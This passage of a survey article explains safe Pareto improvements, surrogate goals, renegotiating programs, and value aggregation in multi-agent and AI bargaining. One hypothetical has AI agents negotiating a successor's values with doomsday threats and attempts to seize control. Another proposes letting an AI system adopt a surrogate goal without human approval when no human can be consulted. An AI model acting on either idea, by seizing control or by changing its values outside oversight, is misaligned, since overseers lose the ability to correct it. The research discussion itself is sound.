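The SPI changes only the war outcome, and replacing it raises each country's payoff by 4. Each country's expected gain is therefore four times the probability of war. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each delegate invades a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen and the SPI raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries can agree to the SPI without knowing any of these figures.

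The altered payoff is essential because, if the delegates treated rival claims as worth 1, claiming would be better than abstaining whatever the other side did. Both would always claim, and each country would get 1, even if its delegate would otherwise have won the desert, worth 2. Treating the harmless clash as a war keeps the delegates as cautious as before, which preserves each country's bargaining position.

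The instructions must also be conditional. If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade and gain 5. Each country therefore tells its delegate to follow the agreement if the other country has given a matching instruction, and otherwise to invade. Bobbesia gets at most 0 against an invader and at least 0 under the agreement, so it can't gain by giving a different instruction. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can support any SPI in equilibrium. Their proof requires that the default give each principal at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff.

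### Outcome correspondence

The claim that delegates will play the two games in the same way depends on two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that is worse than some other available action whatever the other players do, and that removing such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game. The second is that delegates play two games in the same way if the games are isomorphic and have no strictly dominated actions. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant turns one into the other.

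Each assumption gives an outcome correspondence, which is a rule linking the outcomes of two games. For each outcome of the first game, the rule Φ lists the outcomes that the second could then have. Oesterheld and Conitzer write Γ ~Φ Γ′ when

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

In the Demand Game, the first assumption links the full game to the smaller one in which the countries only invade or defend. The second links that smaller game to the one in which they claim or abstain. Together, these links give the replacements in the table. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that one game is an SPI on another if and only if a correspondence links every outcome only to outcomes at least as good for everyone. The principals can therefore prove an improvement without predicting how the delegates will play either game.

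Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions don't contradict each other by imagining delegates who satisfy both. The delegates own copies of the same book, which has one page for each possible game structure, with a recommended action for each player. A delegate crosses out the strictly dominated actions, finds the page that matches the remaining game and translates the recommendation back into the game at hand. It reaches the same page whatever order it crosses the actions out in.

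Real delegates might not satisfy these assumptions. The first, that they never choose a dominated option, can fail if they can make commitments of their own or expect to meet again. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation may be sensible even though cheating dominates it in each round. The second, that they play games with the same payoff structure in the same way, ignores context. Schelling noted that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, and a human delegate might hesitate to order an invasion but happily send a leader to make a claim, even if the payoffs are identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest treating relevant context as part of the game's description. The second assumption would then not apply to games whose contexts differ in relevant ways, so fewer improvements would be provably safe.

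### When an SPI exists and how hard it is to find

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, prove that these two assumptions support only two kinds of strict SPI. In the first, every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the old one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, delegates who can only cooperate get 3 each instead of the 2 they would get by cheating. In the second, the new game has the same structure as the old one once the players have removed dominated actions, and each outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart. The Demand Game's SPI is the second kind, because no single outcome is at least as good for both countries as every default outcome.

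Improvements that preserve the game's structure can be hard to find. Removing the dominated actions is quick, but the principals must then match the remaining actions to actions in the original game so that no outcome gets worse for anyone. The Demand Game has only 144 possible matches. If each delegate had 20 actions and 10 of them remained, there would be more than 10²³. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete, even for two players. This means a proposed match is easy to check, but no known method finds a suitable one quickly in every case. Trying every match is still practical when only a few actions remain.

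Some games have no SPI because they have no suitable outcome to replace the conflict. If Aliceland and Bobbesia could only invade or defend, any rearrangement of the actions would replace a better outcome with war.

The principals can overcome this obstacle through better coordination if they can invent token actions with no effect of their own and translate each combination of tokens into any lottery over the real outcomes. The delegates choose tokens as if they were choosing whether to invade or defend. If both choose the token for invading, both must defend under the agreement, and each country gets 1. A strict SPI then exists whenever the delegates might reach an outcome for which some lottery is better for at least one principal and worse for none. If the principals know which outcomes are possible, they can find a strict SPI quickly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

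The delegates must be able to see each other's tokens and then carry out the corresponding outcome together. This coordination must not change what the outcomes are worth. In Chicken, drivers may win admiration only because they risk a crash, so an agreement that removed the risk could also remove the admiration.

Requiring an improvement to be safe can mean giving up a larger average gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the delegates might reach outcomes worth (4, 0) and (0, 4). If these are the only possibilities and are equally likely, each principal gets 2 on average. Another outcome would give each principal 3, but the delegates never reach it by default because it requires dominated actions. Always choosing that outcome would raise both averages by 1, but no SPI can do this, because a principal who would have got 4 would then get 3. Principals who agree on the probabilities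 could do better with an ordinary agreement, but a principal who was confident of getting 4 would refuse it.

### Inferring improvements from other assumptions

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the method to anyone who can choose which game others will play, such as an auction designer. It treats each game as an unknown whose value is the outcome the players will reach. Each outcome correspondence is a constraint on a pair of these unknowns. One game is a safe improvement on another if its outcome is at least as good in every assignment of outcomes that satisfies the constraints. The ranking of outcomes can reflect the players' preferences or the designer's.

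A constraint on how people play two games can be weaker than the claim that they will play both in the same way. Suppose two players each choose between a high and a low action. If both choose high, they get 8 each, and if both choose low, they get 7 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose high gets 0 and the other gets 4. Then suppose the payoffs change slightly in ways that only make the high action more attractive to each player. It seems reasonable to assume that anyone who would have chosen high before will still do so, while someone who would have chosen low might choose either action.

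With arbitrary constraints of this kind, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single assignment that satisfies the constraints and makes somebody worse off rules out a safe improvement, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that no such assignment exists. The designer can instead use quick rules, such as joining two correspondences that share a game, but these rules miss some improvements.

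Oesterheld and Conitzer identify a condition under which the quick rules miss no safe improvements. It must be possible to rank each game's outcomes so that, whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair that combines the higher-ranked outcome from each game. The assumptions about dominated actions, isomorphic games and more attractive actions meet this condition, as does the assumption that players reach an equilibrium without randomising in games that have such an equilibrium. Given a finite list of games and the correspondences between them, a designer who relies on these assumptions can therefore find every safe improvement in a reasonable time. Finding a safe improvement in the 2021 model is hard because the principals could design an enormous number of games.

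### Promises that others can check afterwards

An SPI that alters a delegate's payoffs works only if the other side can verify that the delegate acts on them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that such verification seems impossible when people make the decisions in their own minds. They study promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, so that a court or the players' reputations can enforce them. With such promises, the original players can play the modified game without delegates.

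The simplest such promise is disarmament, a commitment not to take certain actions. Suppose Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and gains by adding loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but is less flexible. If Alice promised their friends that she wouldn't add loopholes, Bob would have no reason to insist on a simple contract. With a flexible contract, every combination of demands is worth 1 more to each of them. For example, if both make medium demands, each gets 5 instead of 4.

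Disarmament can't replace altered payoffs in every game. In the Demand Game, for instance, promising not to raise armies would not be enough. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a problem most researchers believe is neither easy nor NP-complete. Deciding whether any disarmament SPI exists is NP-complete, even when only one player can disarm.

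Players can also commit to resolving a dispute through a token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries that dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. By default, each claims the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the part in the other's territory, but neither does so by default because doing so alone provokes international outrage. If both claim the whole seaway, and one sends its navy while the other makes an announcement, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, which is higher than any total they could reach by default.

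In the token game, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They then use a public source of randomness, such as a coin toss, to select a real outcome and carry it out.

| Written choices | Default payoffs | Average token payoffs | Lottery over real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% (2, 2), 40% (8, −1), 40% (−1, 8) |
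| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 (8, −1), 1/3 (−1, 8) |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 (8, −1), 2/3 (−1, 8) |
| Both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% (2, 2), 50% (−10, −10) |

Every token payoff is 2 plus 0.6 times the default payoff, so the two games have the same structure. If the countries play both the same way, neither does worse on average and at least one does better.

If both countries write "navy", there is a one-half chance that they must actually go to war. The players respond to real payoffs, so the clash must stay harmful enough to keep them cautious. If it became harmless, both might always write "navy", and the token game would no longer correspond to the original dispute. The scheme also protects each country only on average. A country that writes "navy" when the other writes "announcement" has an expected payoff of 5, but one time in three it gets −1 and must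 accept this.

For two players, whether such a token game exists depends mainly on how many default outcomes are already efficient, even compared with lotteries over the real outcomes. If none are efficient, such a game exists. If two or more are efficient and have different payoffs, no such game exists. If exactly one is efficient, it depends on where that outcome lies in each player's range of payoffs.

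To preserve the game's structure, each player's token payoffs must be a linear function of their default payoffs. An efficient outcome has to keep its payoffs, which fixes one point on each player's line. Two such outcomes fix the whole line, so no payoffs can change. In the Demand Game, every default outcome except war is efficient, so no token game of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's kind can make war even slightly less harmful without making another outcome worse for somebody. Delegates with altered payoffs, however, can remove the war entirely.

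Finding such token games is easier than finding a disarmament. When the players can use lotteries, an algorithm can quickly decide whether a suitable token game exists. If each pair of tokens must lead to a single real outcome, the problem is still tractable for any fixed number of players.

If the players can prove what they would have done by default, they can also promise to replace only the bad outcomes, for example by both sending leaders whenever both would have invaded. If every player can prove this and they can act together, a strict SPI exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains in the default game after they remove dominated actions. The proof is possible in special cases, such as when a player has publicly decided to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. But a government that decides in secret whether to invade would find it hard to prove what it would have done.

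### Better than the default, but perhaps not the best choice

An SPI guarantees an improvement on the default, but that doesn't show that a party should prefer it to every other commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of an SPI that only one player has to adopt illustrates this. Two players each deploy a robot, and each robot chooses between two projects. Player 1's robot can also steal from a shared resource that player 2's robot manages. Since stealing is always better for player 1, player 2's robot restricts access, which makes both robots less productive.

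Player 1 can forbid its robot to steal and have it choose a project using the payoffs it would have faced without that ban. Player 2's robot then has no reason to restrict access. Both players do better, whichever projects the robots would have chosen.

| Projects chosen by the robots | Default payoffs | Payoffs under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Player 1's robot chooses 1, player 2's chooses 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
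| Player 1's robot chooses 2, player 2's chooses 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both choose project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

But player 1 could commit its robot not to steal and always to choose project 2. The best response for player 2's robot is to allow free access and also choose project 2, which gives player 1 a payoff of 5. The SPI never gives player 1 more than 5 and may give it only 2. If player 1 expects player 2 to make the best response, it has no reason to choose the SPI.

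Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that player 2 might resist such a commitment. If both robots would have chosen project 1 by default, the commitment reduces player 2's payoff from 4 to 3. Some people punish treatment they consider unfair even when doing so leaves them worse off, and a player who expects further encounters may want a reputation for resisting coercion. The SPI gives player 2 no such reason to resist, because it never leaves player 2 worse off than the default. This argument supports the SPI only if player 1 believes that player 2 is likely to refuse unfair treatment.

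Oesterheld described the general problem in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As the Center on Long-Term Risk explains it, the 2021 model assumes that the delegates will play the original game unless the principals choose an SPI. For each way the delegates might play that game, the SPI gives a better result. The proof doesn't compare the SPI with commitments that aren't SPIs.

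In the Demand Game, Aliceland could order its delegate to invade whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia learns of the order in time and only defends, Aliceland gets 2, the most it could get under the SPI. If Bobbesia has given the same order, both get −3. To compare this gamble with the SPI, Aliceland must estimate how likely Bobbesia is to yield, and SPIs were supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. The proof that conditional instructions form an equilibrium shows only that Aliceland should follow the agreement if Bobbesia has already given the matching instruction. An order to invade, paired with an order to defend, is also an equilibrium.

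One proposed solution is for a party to decide first whether to adopt a surrogate goal and only later what other commitments to make. The first choice is then between making the later decisions with the surrogate goal and making them without it. A commitment to invade no longer competes with the surrogate goal, because the party can still consider it afterwards. However, the party must not let its expectation of having the goal influence anything it does beforehand. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to hand their resources in 20 years to an AI system with a surrogate goal. If they make many decisions differently in the meantime because they expect this protection, the two choices are no longer separate.

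The other solution is to find a change that improves on any set of original plans, including unconditional commitments. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to do this by letting each party keep its plan and add a clause that replaces conflict with something better for everyone. Aliceland could still order its delegate to invade, but add that both countries will send only their leaders if Bobbesia has also ordered an invasion and included a matching clause. Any commitment that seemed better than the SPI can then be improved in the same way, so no default has to be singled out. The improved version is guaranteed to be at least as good only if the other parties also add the clause and nobody responds to the extra protection by demanding more.

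## Whether each party would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

A party can have reason to refuse even an SPI that would benefit everyone, because each party decides for itself whether to join, and the others may change their plans in response to its decision.

In the example of the two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time, principal 1 prefers the first slot and principal 2 the second. Each gets a payoff of 3 from its favourite slot, 1 from either of the others and 0 if the assistants clash. Suppose the principals consider an SPI under which they meet in the third slot whenever their assistants would otherwise clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes three reasons why a principal might hesitate to agree.

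The other side may join and then bargain harder, because a clash is now less bad for it. Suppose a principal can either toss a coin between the first two slots, which is worth 2 on average, or insist on its favourite. Without the SPI, insisting is better only if its opponent yields more than two thirds of the time. With the SPI, a clash still gives the principal 1, so the threshold falls to half.

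The other side may also refuse the SPI and bargain harder against a party that has agreed to it, perhaps because it takes a willingness to soften conflict as a sign of fear. The SPI would then give no protection, since it needs both sides to agree. A party may even refuse in order to look aggressive, an obstacle to SPIs listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page.

Finally, both sides may want an SPI but insist on different ones. Settling every clash by meeting in the first slot is also an SPI, and so is settling every clash by meeting in the second. If each principal accepts only the version that favours it, they still clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem.

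### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues address these worries with a program game. Each principal submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing an action, here a time slot. Neither principal knows which program the other will submit, so each picks the program with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

A renegotiation program adds a few steps to a default program. When it meets another renegotiation program, it does the following:

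1. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
2. It selects a replacement for that outcome, which must be at least as good for both principals.
3. It checks whether the other program has selected the same replacement.
4. If so, it plays its part in the replacement. If not, it plays its part in the default outcome.

Against any other kind of program, it runs its default program.

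Suppose each default program always chooses its principal's favourite slot. If both renegotiation programs replace a clash with the third slot, the principals meet then and each gets a payoff of 1. If instead one default program would have chosen the other principal's favourite slot, the principals still meet in that slot, because no replacement is better for one of them without being worse for the other.

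The replacement can still involve conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI system. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Both can keep these demands and add that, if talks fail, they will each try to seize control without using doomsday devices. Both prefer this fight to the default.

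Adding renegotiation to a default program never lowers the principal's payoff, whatever the other program does. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or selects a different replacement, both sides act as they would have by default. If it selects the same replacement, both do at least as well as before. A principal who breaks ties in favour of renegotiation will therefore always add it.

This argument assumes that nobody punishes others for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because a renegotiation program behaves just like its default when no renegotiation happens, so the other side has no obvious reason to treat it differently.

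But if a party studies the other side's plans closely and adapts to them, the other side can exploit this by planning to be stubborn. The party may therefore prefer to base its demands only on crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, and demand more from those who do. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this among the notable objections it has yet to resolve.

### Choosing between improvements

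Renegotiation programs of this kind must select exactly the same replacement, so they don't solve the SPI selection problem. The problem may grow as parties find more ways to improve on conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies a token game in which players can pay each other depending on the result. In tests on randomly generated games, these payments made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable.

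One of their examples is a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If they crash, each loses 9. The second driver can also concede completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never do this by default, but the option raises the largest possible total payoff from 6 to 8, and payments let the drivers divide that total in any way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct an SPI that treats the drivers alike, so that each gets 4 instead of 3 when both would have swerved. But the drivers could instead add 2 to the first driver's payoff in every outcome and nothing to the second's, or the reverse. All three arrangements preserve the structure of the game and leave nobody worse off than the default, so each driver can hold out for the one they prefer.

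Oesterheld and Conitzer informally suggested that a party could accept whichever SPI the others demand, as long as it can't be safely improved further. Oesterheld has since argued that this can be worthwhile when every such SPI makes one of the outcomes much better for the party. He concedes that in other games, choosing an SPI is no easier than settling the original dispute.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution that doesn't require either side to give way like this. Each program announces a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient within the overlap. Principal 1 might accept the first slot and everything worse than it for both sides, including the third slot. If principal 2 is accommodating, they may meet in the first slot, and if not, the third slot is still available.

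A larger set also carries a risk, because the rule might pick the third slot when it would otherwise have picked something better for principal 1. Each program can avoid this by reading how the other chooses its set and adding outcomes only when they would improve on what the two would have reached without them.

Neither principal has a reason to prefer one fixed rule to another, because they can adjust their sets to reach the same outcomes whichever rule they use. They still have to agree on a rule, just as they have to agree on a programming language.

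### The Pareto meet minimum

The outcomes that a party can safely add depend on the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each party the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are the first slot, the second slot and lotteries between them. The lowest payoff each principal gets in these is 1, which is also what the third slot gives them.

Let m₁ and m₂ be the minimum payoffs of parties 1 and 2, and suppose their programs would otherwise reach an outcome worth u₁ and u₂. Party 1 then adds every outcome in which

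party 1 gets at least max(m₁, u₁), and

party 2 gets exactly max(m₂, u₂).

Principal 1 is willing to raise principal 2 to its minimum but no further. After a clash, principal 1 adds every outcome worth exactly 1 to principal 2 and at least 1 to itself. These are the third slot, the first slot and lotteries between them. Principal 2 adds the third slot, the second slot and lotteries between those. The third slot is the only outcome both add.

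The proof that a party can't lose by doing this has two cases. If the other side's set contains none of the added outcomes, nothing changes. If it contains some, the rule now picks an outcome at least as good for both parties as before. This step requires a rule under which adding outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the current choice never makes anyone worse off. It also requires a second assumption about punishment, that the other side will respond to the added outcomes only by adding some of them to its own set. Since the new outcomes never give the other side more than the larger of its minimum and what it would have got anyway, it seems to have no reason to respond by demanding more.

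Each party therefore does at least as well by adding these outcomes, whatever it believes about the other's demands. If both add them, their sets overlap at a point where each gets at least its minimum. The principals don't have to agree in advance on a particular SPI, and the result extends to any number of parties.

The value of this guarantee depends on how bad it would be to give in completely. In the worked example of a threat, the efficient outcomes are no threat (0, 0) and a concession (10, −10), with the threatener's payoff first. The minimum is therefore 0 for the threatener and −10 for the target. If the target refuses, a lottery could give both parties these payoffs on average. The threatener would carry out the threat with probability 5/16, receive the payment with probability 1/16 and otherwise drop the threat. This would reduce the target's expected loss from 30 to 10.

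But a threatener that can count on this lottery loses nothing when the target refuses. It then benefits on average from making the threat whenever there is any chance of a concession, instead of only when that chance exceeds 1/6. The target also has less reason to concede, because refusing leaves it no worse off on average than conceding. The guarantee could therefore lead to more disputes, even though it limits the damage from each one.

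In the Demand Game, the guarantee may not help at all, depending on which outcomes the countries count as possible. If they can only invade or defend, each gets at least 0 in every efficient outcome, compared with −3 from a war. But a country without an army can lose its own territory, which leaves it with −5 and the invader with 5. That outcome is also efficient, because no other outcome is as good for the invader. If the countries include it, the guaranteed minimum for each falls to −5, which is worse than the −3 they get from a war.

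### Why the guarantee can't be higher

Both principals would prefer a coin toss between the first two slots to the third slot, since the coin toss is worth 2 to each of them on average. But if principal 1 adds the coin toss to its set, principal 2 has a reason to remove principal 1's favourite slot from its own set, so that the rule can't pick that slot. Principal 1 could then end up worse off for adding the coin toss, and the assumption that nobody punishes principal 1 for doing so would no longer be plausible.

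Renegotiating over several rounds doesn't solve this. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider programs that treat the result of each round as the starting point for the next. They prove that in any game where the two parties can't both get their best payoff, they can finish arbitrarily close to the minimum even if every round makes both better off.

For example, suppose principal 1 is nearly certain that by the last round principal 2 will accept any outcome that gives principal 1 up to 2.9. An efficient outcome worth 2.9 to principal 1 is worth 1.1 to principal 2, so principal 1 plans never to offer principal 2 more than 1.1. If principal 2 has the same belief about principal 1, each finishes with about 1.1, although the coin toss would have given each of them 2. Both reason correctly from their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong.

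These results also assume that the parties know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code exactly. A party with private information could misstate its payoffs, and the others might not be able to work out its minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that similar SPIs are possible with private information, but leave the proof to future work.

### The caravan and the bandits

Renegotiation seems safe if a party's other plans stay fixed. The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík objected that having SPIs available can change those plans. He imagined a merchant's caravan carrying goods worth 10 through a forest full of bandits. The caravan has to spend 1 on food, and so do the bandits, unless they leave the caravan alone and forage instead.

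| What happens | Merchant | Bandits |
|---|---|---|
| The bandits leave the caravan alone | 9 | 0 |
| Armed bandits make a demand and the caravan gives in | 3 | 3 |
| Armed bandits make a demand and the caravan resists | −2 | −2 |
| Unarmed bandits make a demand and the caravan gives in | 4 | 4 |
| Unarmed bandits make a demand and the caravan resists | 9 | −1 |

An armed ambush tramples goods worth 2 even if the caravan gives in, and a fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides. By default, the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in, so each side gets 3. Under the safe Pareto improvement, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. Whether the caravan gives in or resists, both sides do better than if the bandits had come armed.

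Now suppose the merchant decides how to instruct the caravan while the bandit leader decides whether to use the SPI. Kovařík assumes that the bandits will make a demand in any case. They do better unarmed whatever the caravan does, getting 4 rather than 3 if it gives in and −1 rather than −2 if it resists. The merchant can foresee this and orders the caravan to resist, because against unarmed bandits it earns 9 by resisting and only 4 by giving in. The only equilibrium therefore gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1, which leaves the bandits 4 worse off because a harmless form of conflict became available.

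The merchant doesn't have to plan this. If some merchants happen to hire stubborn guards, they will earn more once the bandits are unarmed, and other merchants may copy them. Kovařík showed that a population in which successful strategies spread ends up at the same equilibrium as two rational players.

Few people would mind if bandits did badly. If they could earn 1 as farmers, they would leave the forest and caravans could travel safely. But Kovařík pointed out that the same payoffs could describe rangers who keep the forest free of monsters and live on what they collect from caravans. If the rangers became farmers, a merchant who sent a caravan would get −1, so the merchant would stay at home and get 0. The rangers would get 1, although they and the merchant each got 3 before anyone thought of the SPI.

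The result changes if the same merchant and bandits meet indefinitely and care about their average payoffs. The bandits can come unarmed on the understanding that they will bring weapons in future if the caravan resists. This can sustain the outcome worth 4 to each side, but many other outcomes are possible.

If the bandits can visibly commit before the merchant gives any instructions, they do best by committing to come armed, because the merchant will then order the caravan to give in and the bandits will get 3 instead of −1. Kovařík reached the same conclusion for a merchant who can predict what the bandits will do. In both cases the bandits refuse the SPI, and each side misses out on the extra 1 it could have gained.

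Kovařík's example is consistent with the result of DiGiovanni and colleagues. Once the merchant has ordered the caravan to resist, the bandits prefer to use the SPI, since they lose 1 instead of 2. They are worse off because the merchant gave that order expecting them to use it. A party can therefore be willing to join an SPI even though it would be better off if the SPI had never been available.

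The choice of SPI also matters. Kovařík's SPI gives the merchant a much higher payoff for resisting than for giving in. The Pareto meet minimum would not. The efficient outcomes are the bandits leaving the caravan alone (9, 0) and the caravan giving in to unarmed bandits (4, 4), so the minimum is 4 for the merchant and 0 for the bandits. A caravan that resisted and fell back on the minimum would therefore gain no more than one that gave in peacefully, but the merchant would no longer face the loss of 2 that made resisting unattractive.

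The published program makes this weakness worse. Lukas Finnveden noticed that it offers the minimum as a fallback to any program that renegotiates in the right format, even one made more demanding because of the offer, so a party risks little by bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes to offer the fallback only to those who don't bargain harder because of it. This would remove the incentive, since a party that bargained harder would lose the fallback. The repair looks straightforward, but the center's researchers have yet to confirm formally that it works.

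Oesterheld replied to Kovařík that he already knew that parties must behave as they would have without SPIs, and that he thought this was often realistic. An agent that immediately adopts a surrogate goal will make all its later decisions with that goal. Parties might also use an SPI in an isolated dispute that has little effect on their other choices. In his example, two people send lawyers to negotiate and sign a contract to pay the lawyers according to the altered payoffs. One of the two people might beg their lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer earns more by ignoring the plea.

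Oesterheld acknowledged that clients might choose more aggressive lawyers because the SPI makes failed negotiations less harmful, but he doubted that clients could easily tell which lawyers are aggressive. Kovařík suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, though he agreed that the problem should be smaller in one-off disputes, where nobody has had a chance to learn which lawyers do best. They disagree partly about how often people can choose a negotiator without thinking about the SPI, and neither offered evidence about real negotiations.

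### Keeping demands where they were

A party will be more willing to join an SPI if it knows that joining won't lead the other side to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed two ways to make this condition precise:

- **Participation independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side had not joined the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not join.

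An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose it expects the other side to join, so it decides to demand 60% of a resource and keeps to that demand whether or not the other side joins. This satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would stay out, it violates foreknowledge independence. If the other side does stay out and demands 50%, the two demands add up to 110%, and the agent's expectation causes a conflict.

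The merchant behaves in the same way. The order to resist applies whether or not the bandits are armed, so it satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because a merchant who had known that the bandits would come armed would have ordered the caravan to give in. Participation independence gives the bandits a reason to join, since refusing wouldn't soften the merchant's order, but it doesn't protect them from that order. Foreknowledge independence would protect them, because the caravan would then give in and both sides would get 4.

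A party that joins a safe Pareto improvement with a participation-independent agent has at least as strong a bargaining position as if it had refused. When both sides choose their programs simultaneously, participation independence and the assumptions about punishment are enough for each side to prefer joining.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers think it is important. One advantage is that it protects those who never join, because adopting an SPI can't make conflict with them more likely if an AI system demands no more than it would have without any hope of an SPI. But this may require developers to plan more carefully, because their expectations about SPIs could easily influence how they train a system long before it negotiates.

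Both conditions depend on facts about what an agent would have done in other circumstances, and agents have reasons to misrepresent those facts. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that each driver in Chicken might justify a larger share by claiming to expect the other to swerve, whatever the driver really believes. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, each side can read the other's program and see how it would have responded to a different program. A party without that ability may fear that the other side has raised its demands and will refuse to offer an improvement.

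A surrogate goal might be easier to check. The principal could give a delegate the goal and let it make all the bargaining decisions, so that the other side would have to verify only the change of goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also left open whether this would be enough.

### Commitments that rule out improvements

Some early decisions could make SPIs impossible later, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls lock-out. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could allow an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. In its agenda, the Center argues that this exception would add little risk of the system acting against its developer's wishes.

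An agent's early decisions can also leave it able to use an SPI but give others no reason to join. If it has already fixed its demands because it expected conflict to be harmless, it may violate foreknowledge independence, and nothing it does later will reassure the other side. If others insist on this condition, an agent has a stronger reason to adopt a surrogate goal before making other commitments.

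The right timing also depends on whether parties commit independently of one another. The existing proofs assume they do, but DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, regards this as unsettled. In practice, one party might announce its commitment first to influence the other, as in a commitment race. It might even base its commitment on the beliefs or decision theory behind the other party's commitment. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't require simultaneous commitments, but still wants to check this more precisely. If parties have weaker reasons to join when one of them moves first, committing too late could rule out an SPI, as could committing too hastily.

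This makes it hard to give AI developers simple advice. Training a system to avoid early commitments might prevent reckless demands, but it might also delay the commitments that make an SPI work. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to focus on clear errors, such as a model that makes an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, or that misunderstands an SPI after reading a definition. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. The center's researchers expect clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and they don't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones.

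They also think advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside help, but they aren't certain enough to ignore the risk of lock-out. In a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, Kovařík asked for a list of concrete situations in which SPIs should help. DiGiovanni agreed that concrete scenarios were important. Such scenarios would make it easier to judge whether real parties can keep their demands independent of the protection they expect, which the merchant in Kovařík's example had no reason to do.

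## How combining human values gives punitive factions leverage

People who must live with one shared decision face a bargaining problem. Value aggregation is any procedure that turns many people's differing values into a single decision or goal, such as a law or the goal of a powerful AI system. A faction is a group of people whose shared values enter the procedure as one party.

A faction that dislikes a proposed result can hold out for a better one, so the outcome depends partly on what happens if the factions never agree (the disagreement point). This matters most when a faction has a punitive preference, meaning that it wants certain others to suffer as an end in itself, not as a means of pressure. If failure to agree gives such a faction some chance of getting its wish, everyone else has a reason to make concessions to it so that it gives up that chance.

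### Four ways to combine values

The moral parliament began as a way for one person to make decisions under moral uncertainty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely that person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

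In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) recommend proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates reach no deal, they vote for their favourites and a lottery decides. Even a small minority might win, so a large majority has a reason to seek a compromise with it. In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 want her to have the pork pie, which the other 60 strongly oppose. Ten of those 60 also strongly oppose the linguine with clams. Nobody strongly opposes the lentil curry, so the parliament would probably settle on it, although few delegates rank it first.

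Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the Nash solution to the same problem. Before multiplying the gains, they raise each theory's gain to the power of its probability, which gives more weight to the more probable theories. But theories in one person's head don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possible disagreement points:

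- The anti-utopia point gives each theory the lowest payoff it gets from any available option, or from any efficient one.
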